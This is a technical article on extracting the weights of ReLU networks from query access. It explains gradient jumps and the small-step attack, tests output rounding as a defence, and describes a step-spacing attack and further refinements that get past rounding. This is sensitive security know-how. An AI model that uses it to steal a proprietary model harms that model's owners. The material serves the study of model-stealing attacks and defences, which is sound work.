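# Model extraction from rounded outputs of ReLU networks by estimating local gradients

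## ReLU networks, query access and rounded outputs

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights and biases. Training sets these numbers, and the company that paid for the training usually keeps them secret. Model extraction is the attempt to recover them, or something just as good, by sending inputs to the trained network and observing its outputs. It works surprisingly well on ReLU networks, a common family, because their input space divides into pieces, and on each piece the network is an affine function, that is, a linear function plus a constant. Someone who can measure the function's slope on enough pieces can work back to the weights. Measuring slopes requires accurate outputs, so an operator can interfere by rounding the outputs before returning them.

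Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish two motives for extraction in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. Some attackers want the model itself without paying to develop it. Others want a copy to help them attack the original, because having the weights makes it much easier to build inputs that fool the original or to find out whether a particular record was in its training data.

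### Linear regions and gradient jumps

ReLU stands for "rectified linear unit", the function σ(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The simplest network built on it has one hidden layer:

f(x) = v·σ(Wx + b) + c

Here x is a list of d input numbers. The hidden layer has h neurons. Neuron j has a weight row w_j, which is row j of the matrix W, and computes w_j·x + b_j. If the result is positive, the neuron is active and outputs that result. Otherwise, it is inactive and outputs zero. The network's output is the sum of the neurons' outputs, weighted by v_j, plus the constant c.

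Suppose someone knows which neurons are active at x. Then σ drops out of the formula. The active neurons contribute v_j(w_j·x + b_j) each and the others contribute nothing, so f is affine near x, and its gradient (the vector of its slopes along the input coordinates) is

∇f(x) = Σ v_j w_j, summed over the active neurons j.

The right-hand side depends on x only through the list of active neurons. That list changes only where some neuron's input w_j·x + b_j passes through zero. The points where this input is zero form the neuron's critical hyperplane, which is a line if the network has two inputs and a plane if it has three. Together, the critical hyperplanes cut the input space into linear regions. No neuron switches inside a region, so the gradient there is constant.

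The sum over active neurons is not much use to an attacker by itself, since it may mix hundreds of weight rows. Comparing two regions is another matter. Take points x_a and x_b on either side of the critical hyperplane of neuron j, with no other critical hyperplane between them. Every other neuron contributes the same term to both gradients, and these terms cancel:

∇f(x_b) − ∇f(x_a) = ±v_j w_j

The sign is plus if neuron j switches on along the way and minus if it switches off. This difference, the gradient jump, is a multiple of a single weight row. This also follows geometrically, because f is continuous and the two affine pieces must therefore agree everywhere on the hyperplane where they meet. Their gradients can then differ only in the direction perpendicular to that hyperplane, which is the direction of w_j.

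The identity holds only if exactly one neuron switches between the two points. If two critical hyperplanes lie between them, the difference is a sum of two terms and is generally parallel to neither weight row. Two neurons with collinear weight rows can share a hyperplane, and then no choice of points makes only one of them switch. A neuron with v_j = 0 also has a hyperplane, but crossing it does not affect the output.

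In networks with more than one hidden layer, f is still affine in each region, but only the first layer's boundaries are flat. Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that, apart from a negligible set of exceptional networks, the boundary of a deeper neuron bends exactly where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. Their proof assumes that neighbouring regions have different affine functions. This assumption fails if a whole layer outputs zero over some stretch of inputs, because several regions then share one function and the boundaries between them cannot be detected from the network's outputs.

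### An example with two neurons

Everything above fits into a network small enough to check by hand:

f(x1, x2) = 0.6σ(x1 + 0.5x2) − 0.4σ(x1 − x2 − 1) + 0.1

The weight rows are (1, 0.5) and (1, −1), with output weights 0.6 and −0.4. At the point (0.5, 0.2) the first neuron's input is 0.6 and the second's is −0.7, so only the first is active. The output is 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.46, and the gradient is 0.6 · (1, 0.5) = (0.6, 0.3).

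With x2 fixed at 0.2, moving left along x1 switches the first neuron off at x1 = −0.1, a distance of 0.6 from the starting point. Moving right switches the second neuron on at x1 = 1.2, a distance of 0.7. Between these boundaries the output is a straight line with slope 0.6. Beyond x1 = 1.2 both neurons are active and the gradient is (0.2, 0.7). At that boundary the gradient changes by (0.2, 0.7) − (0.6, 0.3) = (−0.4, 0.4), which is −0.4 · (1, −1), the second neuron's output weight times its weight row.

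The two critical lines cross, so the plane has four regions:

| Active neurons | f in the region | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | (0, 0) |
| first | 0.6x1 + 0.3x2 + 0.1 | (0.6, 0.3) |
| second | −0.4x1 + 0.4x2 + 0.5 | (−0.4, 0.4) |
| both | 0.2x1 + 0.7x2 + 0.5 | (0.2, 0.7) |

If an attacker skipped the middle stretch and compared the far left (no neuron active) with the far right (both active), the difference would be (0.2, 0.7), which is not a multiple of either weight row.

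### What the attacker sees and wants

Research on these attacks uses the cryptographic term "oracle" for a system that returns the network's output for any input the attacker chooses. The attacker cannot see timings, power consumption, intermediate values or anything else. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, compare this to an attack on a cipher in which the attacker picks the plaintexts, with the network's weights as the key. Someone attacking a network has an advantage, because cipher designers work for decades to withstand such attacks and nobody designs neural networks with them in mind.

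Their threat model also assumes that the attacker knows the number of layers and the number of neurons in each, and can submit any vector of numbers, even one that resembles no real image or record. The oracle returns a single raw number, not just the predicted class, and computes it in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. Carlini and his co-authors consider only the use of ReLU, or another piecewise linear activation, essential to the method, but the other assumptions matter a good deal in practice. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), a paper on extracting weights from power measurements, argues that the efficient attacks of this family depend on high-precision arithmetic and have worked only on relatively small or simple networks.

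Such an attacker cannot determine the exact weights, because different weights can produce the same function. In the example, doubling the first weight row to (2, 1) and halving its output weight to 0.3 leaves the function unchanged at every input. The same holds for any neuron if its incoming weights and bias are multiplied by a positive factor k and its outgoing weights by 1/k. Swapping the two neurons or adding one that never contributes to the output also leaves the function unchanged. Jagielski and colleagues therefore treat exact extraction as a straw man and set functional equivalence as the hardest realistic goal, meaning a network that returns the same output as the original on every input. This usually amounts to recovering the weights up to reordering and positive rescaling, but there are exceptions. Rolnick and Körding exhibit networks with further symmetries, and Carlini and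 colleagues found extracted networks that matched the original almost perfectly even though their weights could not be aligned with the original's.

Negative factors change the function, because σ(−z) is not −σ(z). Reversing the sign of a weight row and its bias leaves the critical hyperplane where it was but swaps its active and inactive sides. In the example, replacing −0.4σ(x1 − x2 − 1) by −0.4σ(−x1 + x2 + 1) makes the second neuron switch off, rather than on, when moving right across the boundary. The gradient jump there is still (−0.4, 0.4), but the two versions of the function differ by the affine term −0.4(x1 − x2 − 1). A gradient jump therefore determines the direction of a weight row only up to sign, and an attacker has to find the sign by other means.

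Even functional equivalence is infeasible in the worst case. Jagielski and colleagues constructed networks with 3k neurons that return zero everywhere except on a tiny fraction of the inputs, about one in p^k if each input coordinate can take p values. Any attack needs on the order of p^k queries to find that fraction. Practical attacks rely on trained networks not being built like this, and they aim only for approximate agreement. Carlini and colleagues require the outputs of the original and extracted networks to differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of the inputs.

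### From given gradients to rounded outputs

The first attacks of this kind were given gradients directly. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, considered services that return the gradient to explain a prediction. They showed that on the order of h log h queries then recover a one-hidden-layer network with linearly independent weight rows, however many inputs it has. Jagielski and colleagues instead estimated gradients by finite differences, dividing the change in the output by a small change in the input. With 64-bit outputs, they recovered first-layer weights to an average precision of 23 bits. In experiments, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers and the second layer of two-layer networks. Carlini and colleagues then made the approach precise and efficient. Their small-step attack, which recovers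 weights from very small input changes, extracted a network of 100,000 parameters in under an hour, with about three million queries and a worst-case output error of 2^−25. They did not study defences, but remarked that adding noise to the computation or returning only the class label would easily break the attack. Rounding came under study in 2026, when Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested it as a defence against the small-step attack in an MIT course project, *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*. To counter the defence, they then built a step-spacing attack, which measures slopes over much wider stretches of input.

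### The rounded oracle

The defence changes one thing. In place of f(x), the oracle returns

f_r(x) = round(f(x)/s) · s

where s is the rounding step, the distance between neighbouring values that the output can take. The integer round(f(x)/s) is the level of the output. Noman and colleagues label their rounding steps by a precision setting N, with s = 2^(1−N), so that raising N by one halves the step. An output range from −1 to 1 is 2^N steps long, which is why N reads naturally as a number of bits. For the example network at (0.5, 0.2), where the true output is 0.46, the rounded oracle behaves as follows:

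| N | Rounding step s | Level | Returned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.0078125 | 59 | 0.4609375 |
| 16 | about 3.1 × 10^−5 | 15,073 | about 0.459991 |
| 32 | about 4.7 × 10^−10 | 987,842,478 | about 0.45999999996 |

The step s is the same however large the outputs are, so N does not give the number of significant bits that survive rounding. If the output weights and the constant of the example are multiplied by 1,000, the network returns 460 instead of 0.46. At N = 8, rounding still moves the output by at most half a step, about 0.004. That is up to 0.85% of the original network's output, but less than a thousandth of a percent of the enlarged network's. Rounding the enlarged network with step s is equivalent to rounding the original with step s/1,000, which amounts to raising N by almost ten. A value of N that protects one network may therefore give no protection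 to another with larger outputs, and any threshold stated in terms of N has been established only for the networks on which it was measured.

Only the network's final output is rounded, so the weights and internal arithmetic keep their full 64-bit precision. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) makes this point when comparing the defence with networks that run in 32-bit or 16-bit arithmetic throughout, where small errors arise at every stage. Rounding the stored weights would instead shift the critical hyperplanes and produce a slightly different ReLU network, whose slopes an attacker could measure as accurately as before. Output rounding leaves the hyperplanes and gradient jumps of f where they were, but queries return a piecewise-constant approximation of f.

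The staircase is also deterministic, so repeating a query gives the attacker no new information, but there is no random noise to deal with either. Noman and colleagues assume that the attacker knows s. This seems a mild assumption, since every returned value is a whole multiple of s and a modest number of answers would normally be enough to work it out. Each answer is off by at most s/2, so the difference between two answers is off by at most s, however close or far apart the two inputs are.

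## Why rounding stops attacks that use very small steps

The small-step attack relies on two measurements. The first locates a critical point, which is a point on some neuron's critical hyperplane. The second compares the slopes on either side of that point to obtain the gradient jump, and from it a weight row. Both subtract outputs at inputs very close together, so the differences are tiny, and rounding can erase them if the rounding step s is larger than they are.

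The attacker takes small steps to avoid crossing other hyperplanes by accident. Suppose that at a critical point of one neuron, every other neuron's input is at least δ away from zero. Carlini and colleagues show that a step shorter than δ divided by the sum of the absolute first-layer weights then leaves all the other neurons in their current state. The attacker does not know δ, but a small enough step will almost always satisfy the condition. With exact arithmetic, the attacker could make the step even smaller without any drawback.

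### Finding a critical point by bisection

The attack picks a random line through input space and looks for places where the output bends. Carlini and colleagues describe the search in terms of slopes. If the slope along the line differs between the two ends of an interval, some neuron must switch in between, so they cut the interval in half and continue. Noman and colleagues describe the check as a comparison of three outputs. For an interval from t_l to t_h with midpoint t_m, let

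D = f(t_m) − ½(f(t_l) + f(t_h))

If f is affine on the interval, D is zero. If |D| reaches a tolerance of about 10^−8, the output bends somewhere in the interval and the search continues. The tolerance cannot be zero because 64-bit arithmetic itself introduces small errors.

In the two-neuron example, with x2 fixed at 0.2 and x1 running from 0.5 to 2.0, the second neuron switches on at x1 = 1.2. The outputs at the left end, midpoint and right end are 0.46, 0.89 and 1.04, so D = 0.89 − 0.75 = 0.14. The left half of the interval gives D = 0.01 and the right half gives zero, so the search continues on the left. In general, if the slope changes by Δ at a distance a from the nearer end of the interval, |D| = Δa/2. Since a is at most half the interval's length and Δ is 0.4 here, |D| is at most a tenth of that length. It therefore shrinks as the search narrows the interval, and falls below 10^−8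 after about 24 halvings.

To save queries, Carlini and colleagues measure the output and the slope at both ends of an interval, extend the two straight lines and calculate where they meet. They then query that point and compare the output with the predicted value. If the two differ, more than one neuron switches in the interval, and they go back to bisection.

Rounding can make the midpoint comparison fail even where the network is exactly affine. If the levels at the two ends add up to an odd number, their average lies halfway between two levels. The midpoint output has to be a whole level, so |D| is half a step. At N = 8, for instance, the ends of the affine stretch from x1 = 1.25 to 2.0 have levels 114 and 133, which average 123.5, and the midpoint has level 124. Half a step is then about 0.004, or 400,000 times the tolerance. The attack therefore treats the stretch as bent and keeps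 halving it until it reaches a point where the rounded output jumps between levels but no neuron switches.

Such false alarms occur when half a rounding step exceeds the tolerance, which is the case up to N = 26. At N = 32, half a rounding step is only 2.3 × 10^−10, too small to cause one. An attacker can also avoid them by raising the tolerance to match the rounding step, as the step-spacing attack does.

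### Reading a weight row from four outputs

Once the attack has a critical point x*, it queries four points on a line through x* in some direction d:

S = f(x* + εd − ηd) − f(x* + εd) − f(x* − εd) + f(x* − εd + ηd)

Noman and colleagues give ε ≈ 10^−5 and η ≈ 10^−6. Two of the points lie on one side of the hyperplane and two on the other. Each pair is a distance η apart, so its difference is η times the slope on that side, up to sign. Adding them gives

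S = η(g_− − g_+)·d

where g_+ and g_− are the gradients on the two sides. Apart from its sign, S is thus the component of the gradient jump along d, multiplied by η.

At the critical point (1.2, 0.2) of the example, the slope along x1 is 0.6 to the left and 0.2 to the right, so S = 0.4η = 4 × 10^−7. Along x2 the slope is 0.7 below the point and 0.3 above it, so S is again 4 × 10^−7, and the two weights have the same absolute value. Their signs are still unknown because S has the same value whether the neuron switches on or off in the direction d. Carlini and colleagues determine the relative signs by measuring again along the sum of the two directions, where the contributions of the two weights add up if their signs are equal and cancel if they are opposite. In the example they cancel, so the weight row is a multiple of (1, −1). A later stage of the attack determines the sign of the whole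 row.

Noman and colleagues put the size of S at about 10^−6 for typical weights. The formula they give for it, ε² times the length of the gradient jump, does not produce this figure, because with ε = 10^−5 the jump would have to be 10,000. The expression with η gives 10^−6 for a jump of about 1, so the figure is right and the formula is probably a mistake.

Each of the four outputs can be off by half a step, so rounding can change S by up to 2s. For the example this means:

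| N | Largest possible error in S | Compared with the true S of 4 × 10^−7 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 9.3 × 10^−10 | 0.2% |
| 16 | 6.1 × 10^−5 | about 150 times as large |
| 8 | 0.016 | about 39,000 times as large |
| 4 | 0.25 | 625,000 times as large |

At N = 16 and below, S is usually zero. All four points lie within 10^−5 of x*, so their outputs differ by much less than one rounding step, and the oracle usually returns the same number for all four. Occasionally a rounding boundary falls between two of the points. S can then be a whole step, which at N = 16 is about 76 times too large.

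### What the attack achieves with 64-bit outputs

Even with the 64-bit arithmetic that the attack assumes, subtracting nearly equal outputs loses precision. Carlini and colleagues report that this loss leaves the first layer's weights accurate to about 20 bits, or 10^−6. In the second layer the error grows to 10^−4, which can make the third layer impossible to recover.

They get the lost precision back by refining each layer before moving on to the next. From the rough weights they calculate points that should lie on a neuron's critical hyperplane, search close to each for the true critical point, and solve for the weight row that fits all the corrected points. This reduces the relative error from 2^−15 to 2^−35 or better. The final results in 2020 were as follows, with 784-128-1 standing for a network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one output:

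| Network | Parameters | Queries | Worst-case output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | about 600,000 | 5.6 × 10^−9 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | about 3 million | 3.7 × 10^−8 |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | about 66,000 | 3.7 × 10^−12 |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | about 140,000 | 2.2 × 10^−12 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | about 230,000 | 9.0 × 10^−8 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | about 370,000 | 6.9 × 10^−13 |

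These were large improvements over earlier attacks. On the 784-32-1 network, the attack by Jagielski and colleagues used half as many queries but left a worst-case error of about 23. Rolnick and Körding's attack failed on the 10-20-20-1 network in all ten attempts. Three of the copies in the table differ from their originals by less than 10^−11, whereas rounding at N = 32 can change a single oracle answer by 2.3 × 10^−10.

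### The test against rounded outputs

Noman and colleagues, whose report has not been peer reviewed, ran the original implementation of the attack against rounded oracles. They trained nine small networks, using three random seeds for each of three architectures (20-10-1, 40-20-1 and 10-15-15-1). Training was brief and used random inputs with binary targets, so the networks had not learned any real task.

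An extraction counted as useful if the attack ran to completion, the error in the network's output stayed below 1 and the recovered weights had a positive number of correct bits. The last condition was necessary because the attack sometimes finished but produced useless results. The group also measured how much rounding distorts the output by dividing the mean absolute rounding error by the mean absolute output over 100,000 random inputs.

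| N | Rounding step s | Useful extractions | Mean relative output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.1 × 10^−19 | 8 of 9 | – |
| 32 | 4.7 × 10^−10 | 0 of 9 | about 10^−10 |
| 16 | 3.1 × 10^−5 | 0 of 9 | about 5 × 10^−6 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 0 of 9 | about 10^−3 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0 of 9 | a few percent |

The row for N = 64 is effectively a control, because the rounding step is no coarser than the spacing of 64-bit numbers for any output above about 0.0005. Rounding doesn't change those outputs, so the one failure in that row must have some other cause.

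The attack failed in all 36 runs with coarser rounding, even though the success criterion was lenient. The test covered only nine small networks, but the result is good evidence that the existing code does not work on a rounded oracle. It is weaker evidence about small-step attacks in general, because nobody had adjusted the code's tolerances to the rounding.

The output errors are about as large as expected. A rounding error averages a quarter of a step, and dividing s/4 by the measured relative errors suggests that these networks' outputs had a typical size of 1 to 2. Small outputs have larger relative errors than these averages. At N = 8, for example, an output of 0.001 is rounded to zero.

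Rounding at N = 32 introduces an error of 10^−10, which is several hundred thousand times larger than the relative spacing between neighbouring 64-bit numbers, roughly 2 × 10^−16. Noman and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe the error as lower than 64-bit floating-point noise and undetectable by any test a user could run. Anyone with the unrounded outputs could see the difference, and a user without them could still notice that every answer is a whole multiple of 2^−31. The error is, however, lower than the noise in 32-bit arithmetic, where the relative spacing is about 10^−7. Since many applications manage with 32 bits or fewer, the error is still negligible for most purposes.

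### Rounding the weights instead

Operators often round a network's weights to save memory, which is called weight quantisation. Noman and colleagues tested whether this would also stop the attack. They rounded each weight matrix to N bits and then ran the network at full precision. The attack remained almost fully successful down to N = 16 and failed only at N = 8.

The attack still works when the weights are rounded, because a network with rounded weights is still a ReLU network and the oracle returns its outputs unrounded. Suppose the operator of the example network rounds its output weights to multiples of 0.25, so that 0.6 and −0.4 become 0.5 and −0.5. This distorts the output far more than rounding the output at N = 8 does. But the second neuron still switches at x1 = 1.2, and S there rises from 4 × 10^−7 to 5 × 10^−7, so it is no harder to measure. The attacker recovers the rounded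 weights, which are the ones the service uses.

Noman and colleagues do not explain why the attack fails when the weights have only 8 bits. Very coarse rounding can set weights to zero or make two weight rows parallel, and either could cause the failure, but this is a guess. They conclude that output rounding is a strictly stronger defence than weight quantisation at the same N. This holds for this attack in the settings they tested, but N bits per weight and N in the output are different quantities, and the comparison does not match the two defences by how much they distort the output.

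### Why the attack already fails at N = 32

At N = 16 and below, rounding swamps both measurements. The failure at N = 32 is harder to explain, because s is then only 4.7 × 10^−10. The tolerance of the midpoint comparison is about 20 times larger than s, and S is about 2,000 times larger for a gradient jump of 1. Noman and colleagues attribute the failure to output differences of 10^−11 or less, which would vanish at N = 32. But they do not say which step of the attack relies on such differences, and Carlini and colleagues report no output differences that small.

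Rounding probably stops the attack because the attack needs to know S much more accurately than to within one rounding step. Carlini and colleagues measure the same weight row at several critical points and then have to identify which measurements belong to the same row. They treat two entries as equal if they differ by less than 10^−5. Measuring a slope to within 10^−5 over a step of 10^−6 requires knowing the output difference to within 10^−5 · 10^−6 = 10^−11. At N = 32, rounding can shift an entry by nearly 10^−3, about a hundred times the tolerance, so measurements of the same row would often fail to match.

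The shortcut for finding critical points may have the same problem. If the attack also measures the shortcut's slopes over steps of 10^−6, they can be off by about 5 × 10^−4. On an interval of length 1 in the example network, this could move the calculated meeting point by roughly 10^−3. All four points of the next measurement would then probably lie on the same side of the hyperplane, where the true S is zero. The final refinement is a less likely cause of failure. Its target accuracy is about 3 × 10^−11, but when it fails, the attack keeps the rougher weights, which would still have counted as useful.

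This explanation is an inference from the tolerances and step sizes in the two papers, and neither paper confirms it. More runs between N = 32 and N = 64, where Noman and colleagues tried no settings, could easily test it. The rounding step first drops below 10^−11 at N = 38, so if the explanation is correct, the unmodified attack should start to recover near there.

It would also mean that rounding at N = 32 hides much less than the result of 0 out of 9 suggests. In the example, S is still accurate to 0.2% at that setting. The large error in the slope comes from dividing a rounding error by a step of 10^−6, and a step a thousand times longer would make it a thousand times smaller.

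## Estimating a slope from rounding levels

The step-spacing attack of Noman and colleagues uses steps long enough for the output to pass through dozens of rounding levels, so an error of one level has little effect on the estimated slope.

### The rounded output as a staircase

Inside one linear region, the true output f along the line x + td, where x is a point and d is a direction of length 1, is linear in t with slope m = ∇f·d. The rounded output is a staircase that follows this line. It stays constant until f reaches a value halfway between two levels, (k + ½)s for some integer k, and then jumps by s. Because f is continuous, the staircase moves only one level at a time.

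Every step of the staircase has height s and width s/|m|, the distance t has to move for f to change by s, so steeper stretches have narrower steps. In the two-neuron example with x2 fixed at 0.2, the output is 0.6x1 + 0.16 between x1 = −0.1 and x1 = 1.2. At N = 8, where s = 2^−7 = 0.0078125, the steps in this range are 0.0130 wide. The point x1 = 0.5 lies on the step for level 59, which runs from 0.4951 to 0.5081. Beyond x1 = 1.2, the slope drops to 0.2 and the steps become 0.0391 wide. To the left of x1 = −0.1, both neurons are inactive, so the output stays at 0.1 and the level at 13.

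In the staircase of rounded outputs, the slope is still a step's height divided by its width, but measuring it requires points far enough apart to lie on different steps.

### Counting levels between two points

Noman and colleagues query the two ends of a probe window, the segment from x − Rd to x + Rd, and compute

estimated slope = (level at x + Rd − level at x − Rd) · s / (2R)

R is half the width of the window, and L is the difference between the two levels. A level multiplied by s is the returned value, so the numerator is the difference between two returned values. The attacker needs to know s only to count levels.

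The error bound takes one line to derive. Write the two answers as f(x + Rd) + e₁ and f(x − Rd) + e₂, where neither rounding error exceeds s/2 in size. If f is affine across the window, the true outputs differ by exactly 2Rm, so

estimated slope = m + (e₁ − e₂)/(2R)

The difference e₁ − e₂ is at most s in size, and the estimate is therefore off by at most s/(2R). For the example at (0.5, 0.2), with a window along x1 and N = 8, the results are:

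| Half-width R | Levels at the two ends | L | Estimated slope | Error bound s/(2R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 59 and 59 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 0.005 | 58 and 59 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 55 and 63 | 8 | 0.625 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 20 and 97 | 77 | 0.602 | 0.0078 |

The true slope is 0.6. The estimate of 0.78 is partly luck, because the left end of that window, at x1 = 0.495, is only 0.00005 to the left of a jump. If the attacker moved the window right by 0.0001, both ends would be on level 59 and the estimate would be zero.

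The true change in output, measured in rounding steps, differs from L by at most 1, so the error is at most 1/|L| of the estimated slope. If the window's position relative to the steps is random, the average error is a third of the worst-case bound s/(2R).

Abad and colleagues derive the same bound in a more general form. If each answer can be off by up to η, and the window extends a distance h₊ to one side of x and h₋ to the other, the slope is off by at most 2η/(h₊ + h₋). Setting η = s/2 and both distances to R gives s/(2R). In their experiments, longer windows helped even without output rounding, when the only errors came from 64-bit arithmetic. On one-hidden-layer networks with random weights, growing the windows as far as possible took about 35 times as many queries as using short windows of fixed length, but reduced the median error in a neuron's normalised weights and bias from 4 ×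 10^−10 to about 5 × 10^−15.

Long windows suit ReLU networks particularly well. On a curved function, a longer step reduces the rounding error but adds another error, because the slope or curvature changes along the way. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, faced this problem with gated linear units, components of many language models that multiply a smoothly curved function of the input by a linear one. Shi and Fu recover the weights from estimated second derivatives. In one experiment, they ran such a block in 64-bit arithmetic and rounded only the returned outputs. They had to increase the step from 0.003 to 0.3 for 32-bit outputs and to 5 for BF16, a coarse 16-bit format. For FP16, another 16-bit format, they combined estimates from steps of 5 and 10 to cancel the main error from the curvature.

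Shi and Fu's copies had median output errors of 0.8% with 32-bit outputs, 1.9% with FP16 and 8% with BF16, although the BF16 result required a looser rule for accepting candidate weights. They could query the block directly, which a language model's public interface does not allow. The step is easier to choose for a ReLU network, because a longer window adds no curvature error until it reaches the boundary of the linear region.

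### Choosing the half-width

The required R depends on the slope, which the attacker does not yet know, so Noman and colleagues find R by trial. They start with a small R and query both ends of the window. If L is below 64, they multiply R by 4 and try again. They also test for linearity with the small-step attack's midpoint comparison, using levels in place of outputs, and halve R if the window appears to have left the region. If they cannot reach 64 levels, they use the widest window that passes the test, provided it spans at least 4 levels. Otherwise they discard the point.

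Starting from R = 0.0005 in the example, the search goes as follows:

| Half-width R | L | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.008 | 1 | 0.488 |
| 0.032 | 5 | 0.610 |
| 0.128 | 20 | 0.610 |
| 0.512 | 78 | 0.595 |

The search stops at R = 0.512, with an estimate 0.8% below the true slope. It needs twelve queries for the ends of the windows and one for the midpoint, which all the windows share. The error bound shrinks steadily as R grows, but the error itself can rise or fall from one width to the next. The estimate at R = 0.128 is only as close as the one at R = 0.032, although its bound is four times smaller.

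If an attacker starts at R = 0.001 and repeatedly multiplies R by 4, the window eventually reaches a half-width of 0.256 and spans 40 levels. The next window, with a half-width of 1.024, extends beyond the region on both sides. If the attacker notices this, they halve R to 0.512 and again obtain 78 levels. Multiplying by 4 quickly passes the widths that are too small to be useful, and if an enlargement fails, halving R twice restores its previous value.

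The error is at most 1.6% of the estimated slope at 64 levels and at most 25% at the fallback of 4 levels. The fallback error can exceed 25% of the true slope, because a window only slightly longer than three steps of the staircase can contain four jumps, which makes the estimate a third too high.

Noman and colleagues also claim to recover gradients with a relative error of about 10^−6, but their stopping rule does not normally achieve this. The last enlargement multiplies R by 4, so L ends up between 64 and 256 unless the first window already spans more levels. Guaranteeing an error of 10^−6 takes a million levels. In the example, a window with R = 0.0004 spans that many at N = 32, so a fairly wide starting window could explain the figure. At N = 18, however, the stretch from x1 = −0.1 to 1.2 covers only about 100,000 levels. The claim is therefore plausible for very fine rounding but not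 for the coarser settings at which the attack also works.

They also describe the method as taking the largest steps that do not cross a boundary, but their rule stops as soon as it reaches 64 levels. In the example with N = 16, it could stop at R = 0.0016, where the guaranteed error is 1.6%. A window of half-width 0.6 would still fit in the region and span more than 23,000 levels, with an error of at most 0.004%. Stopping early saves queries and reduces the risk of crossing a boundary unnoticed, but it loses much of the accuracy available at fine rounding.

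### From one slope to a full gradient

A full gradient requires one window per input coordinate, so the attacker sets d to each coordinate direction in turn and measures the slope. In the example at N = 8, windows with R = 0.5 give 0.602 along x1 and 0.297 along x2, compared with a true gradient of (0.6, 0.3). If the attacker tries six widths per coordinate, as in the search above, each coordinate needs twelve queries plus one shared query at the midpoint, so one gradient of a network with 20 inputs takes 241 queries.

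Both estimates in the example have the same absolute error bound, 0.0078. The relative bound is twice as large for the smaller component because the output passes through half as many levels. A component of 0.01 would have a much larger relative bound. The output would change by 1.28 rounding steps across the same window, so L would be 1 or 2 and the estimate would be 0.008 or 0.016.

Small components also make it harder to reach 64 levels. Along x2, a symmetric window would need a half-width of at least 0.83, but the second neuron switches on at x2 = −0.5, which is 0.7 from the starting point. A symmetric window inside the region can therefore span at most 54 levels. There is no boundary in the other direction, so an attacker could extend the window on that side only. A window from x2 = −0.3 to 1.7 spans 76 levels.

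Abad and colleagues use such asymmetric windows. They double the distance on each side separately until a test fails and keep the last point that passed. If the window for one coordinate is still too short, they keep the other gradient components and retry only that one from another point in the same region, where the gradient is the same. However, to test whether a point is still in the region, they compare the slope there with an initial estimate from small steps, and a coarsely rounded oracle cannot provide that estimate. An attacker facing output rounding would have to combine asymmetric windows with a test based on rounding levels.

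Taken literally, the minimum of 4 levels also makes the attacker discard points where the correct slope is zero. If an input has no effect on the output in some region, L is zero at any width. This happens at every point in the region where both neurons of the example are inactive. It would be better to record the component as zero with an uncertainty of s/(2R).

The attacker wants the direction of a weight row, so an error of 0.006 in one component of the gradient matters little if another component is 0.6. Measuring the gradient is harder in networks with many inputs because all the components can be small at once. If a gradient has 784 components of equal size, each is 1/28 of the gradient's length. A window along one coordinate then spans only 1/28 as many levels as an equally long window in the direction of the gradient.

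### Fitting a line through many points

The level-difference estimator uses only the two ends of the final window. Querying other points inside the window gives more information about the slope, but repeating a query does not. In the example with R = 0.005, the unrounded output changes by 0.768 rounding steps across the window, so the rounded output jumps once in 76.8% of window positions and not at all in the rest. The estimate is 0.78125 with a jump and 0 without one, and its average over all positions is 0.768 · 0.78125 = 0.6, the true slope.

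An attacker can exploit this by querying many points in the window and fitting a least-squares line through the answers. Noman and colleagues did not try this, so its accuracy is a matter of calculation rather than experiment. Suppose that the rounding errors at n evenly spread points behave like independent random numbers between −s/2 and s/2. Each has variance s²/12. The squared distances of the points from the window's centre add up to about n(2R)²/12, and dividing the first quantity by the second gives the variance of the fitted slope. The typical error, in the sense of a standard deviation, is therefore about

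s / (2R√n)

The two-point estimator has a typical error of 0.41 · s/(2R). A fit through 100 points is about four times as accurate, and each further halving of the error requires four times as many points.

At N = 8, eleven equally spaced points from x1 = 0.45 to 0.55 have the levels 55, 56, 57, 57, 58, 59, 60, 60, 61, 62 and 63. The fitted slope is 0.597, whereas the two end points alone gave 0.625. The fitted slope's error is smaller than the typical error of about 0.02 that the formula predicts.

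The same eleven answers also give guaranteed limits on the slope. Each level confines the true output at its point to a band of height s, and the true line must pass through all eleven bands, so its slope must be between 0.558 and 0.625. The two end points alone would allow slopes from 0.547 to 0.703.

The assumption of independent errors can fail because rounding is deterministic. With s = 0.125 and eleven points from x1 = 0 to 1, the output rises by 0.48 rounding steps between neighbouring points, which is so close to half a step that the rounding errors follow a regular pattern. The fitted slope is 0.625, the same as the slope calculated from the two end points alone. Choosing the points at random avoids such patterns, but adding points still helps only up to a limit. With very many points, the fit approaches the best straight line through the staircase, and that line's slope can have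 a relative error of about 1/L². For L = 64 this is about 0.02%, compared with 1.6% for the two-point bound. If all the points lie on one step of the staircase, the fitted slope is zero, however many there are.

### Measuring the distance between two jumps

Most answers from a rounded oracle say only that f lies somewhere within a band of height s. At a jump, however, the attacker knows the value of f exactly, because it must be (k + ½)s. Noman and colleagues describe this property of the staircase, but their estimator does not use it. An attacker could locate two jumps in the same region by bisection, divide the height between them by the distance, and obtain

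slope = (number of levels between the jumps) · s / (distance between the jumps)

The height has no rounding error, so the only error comes from the positions of the jumps. The attacker can make this error as small as the oracle's internal arithmetic allows.

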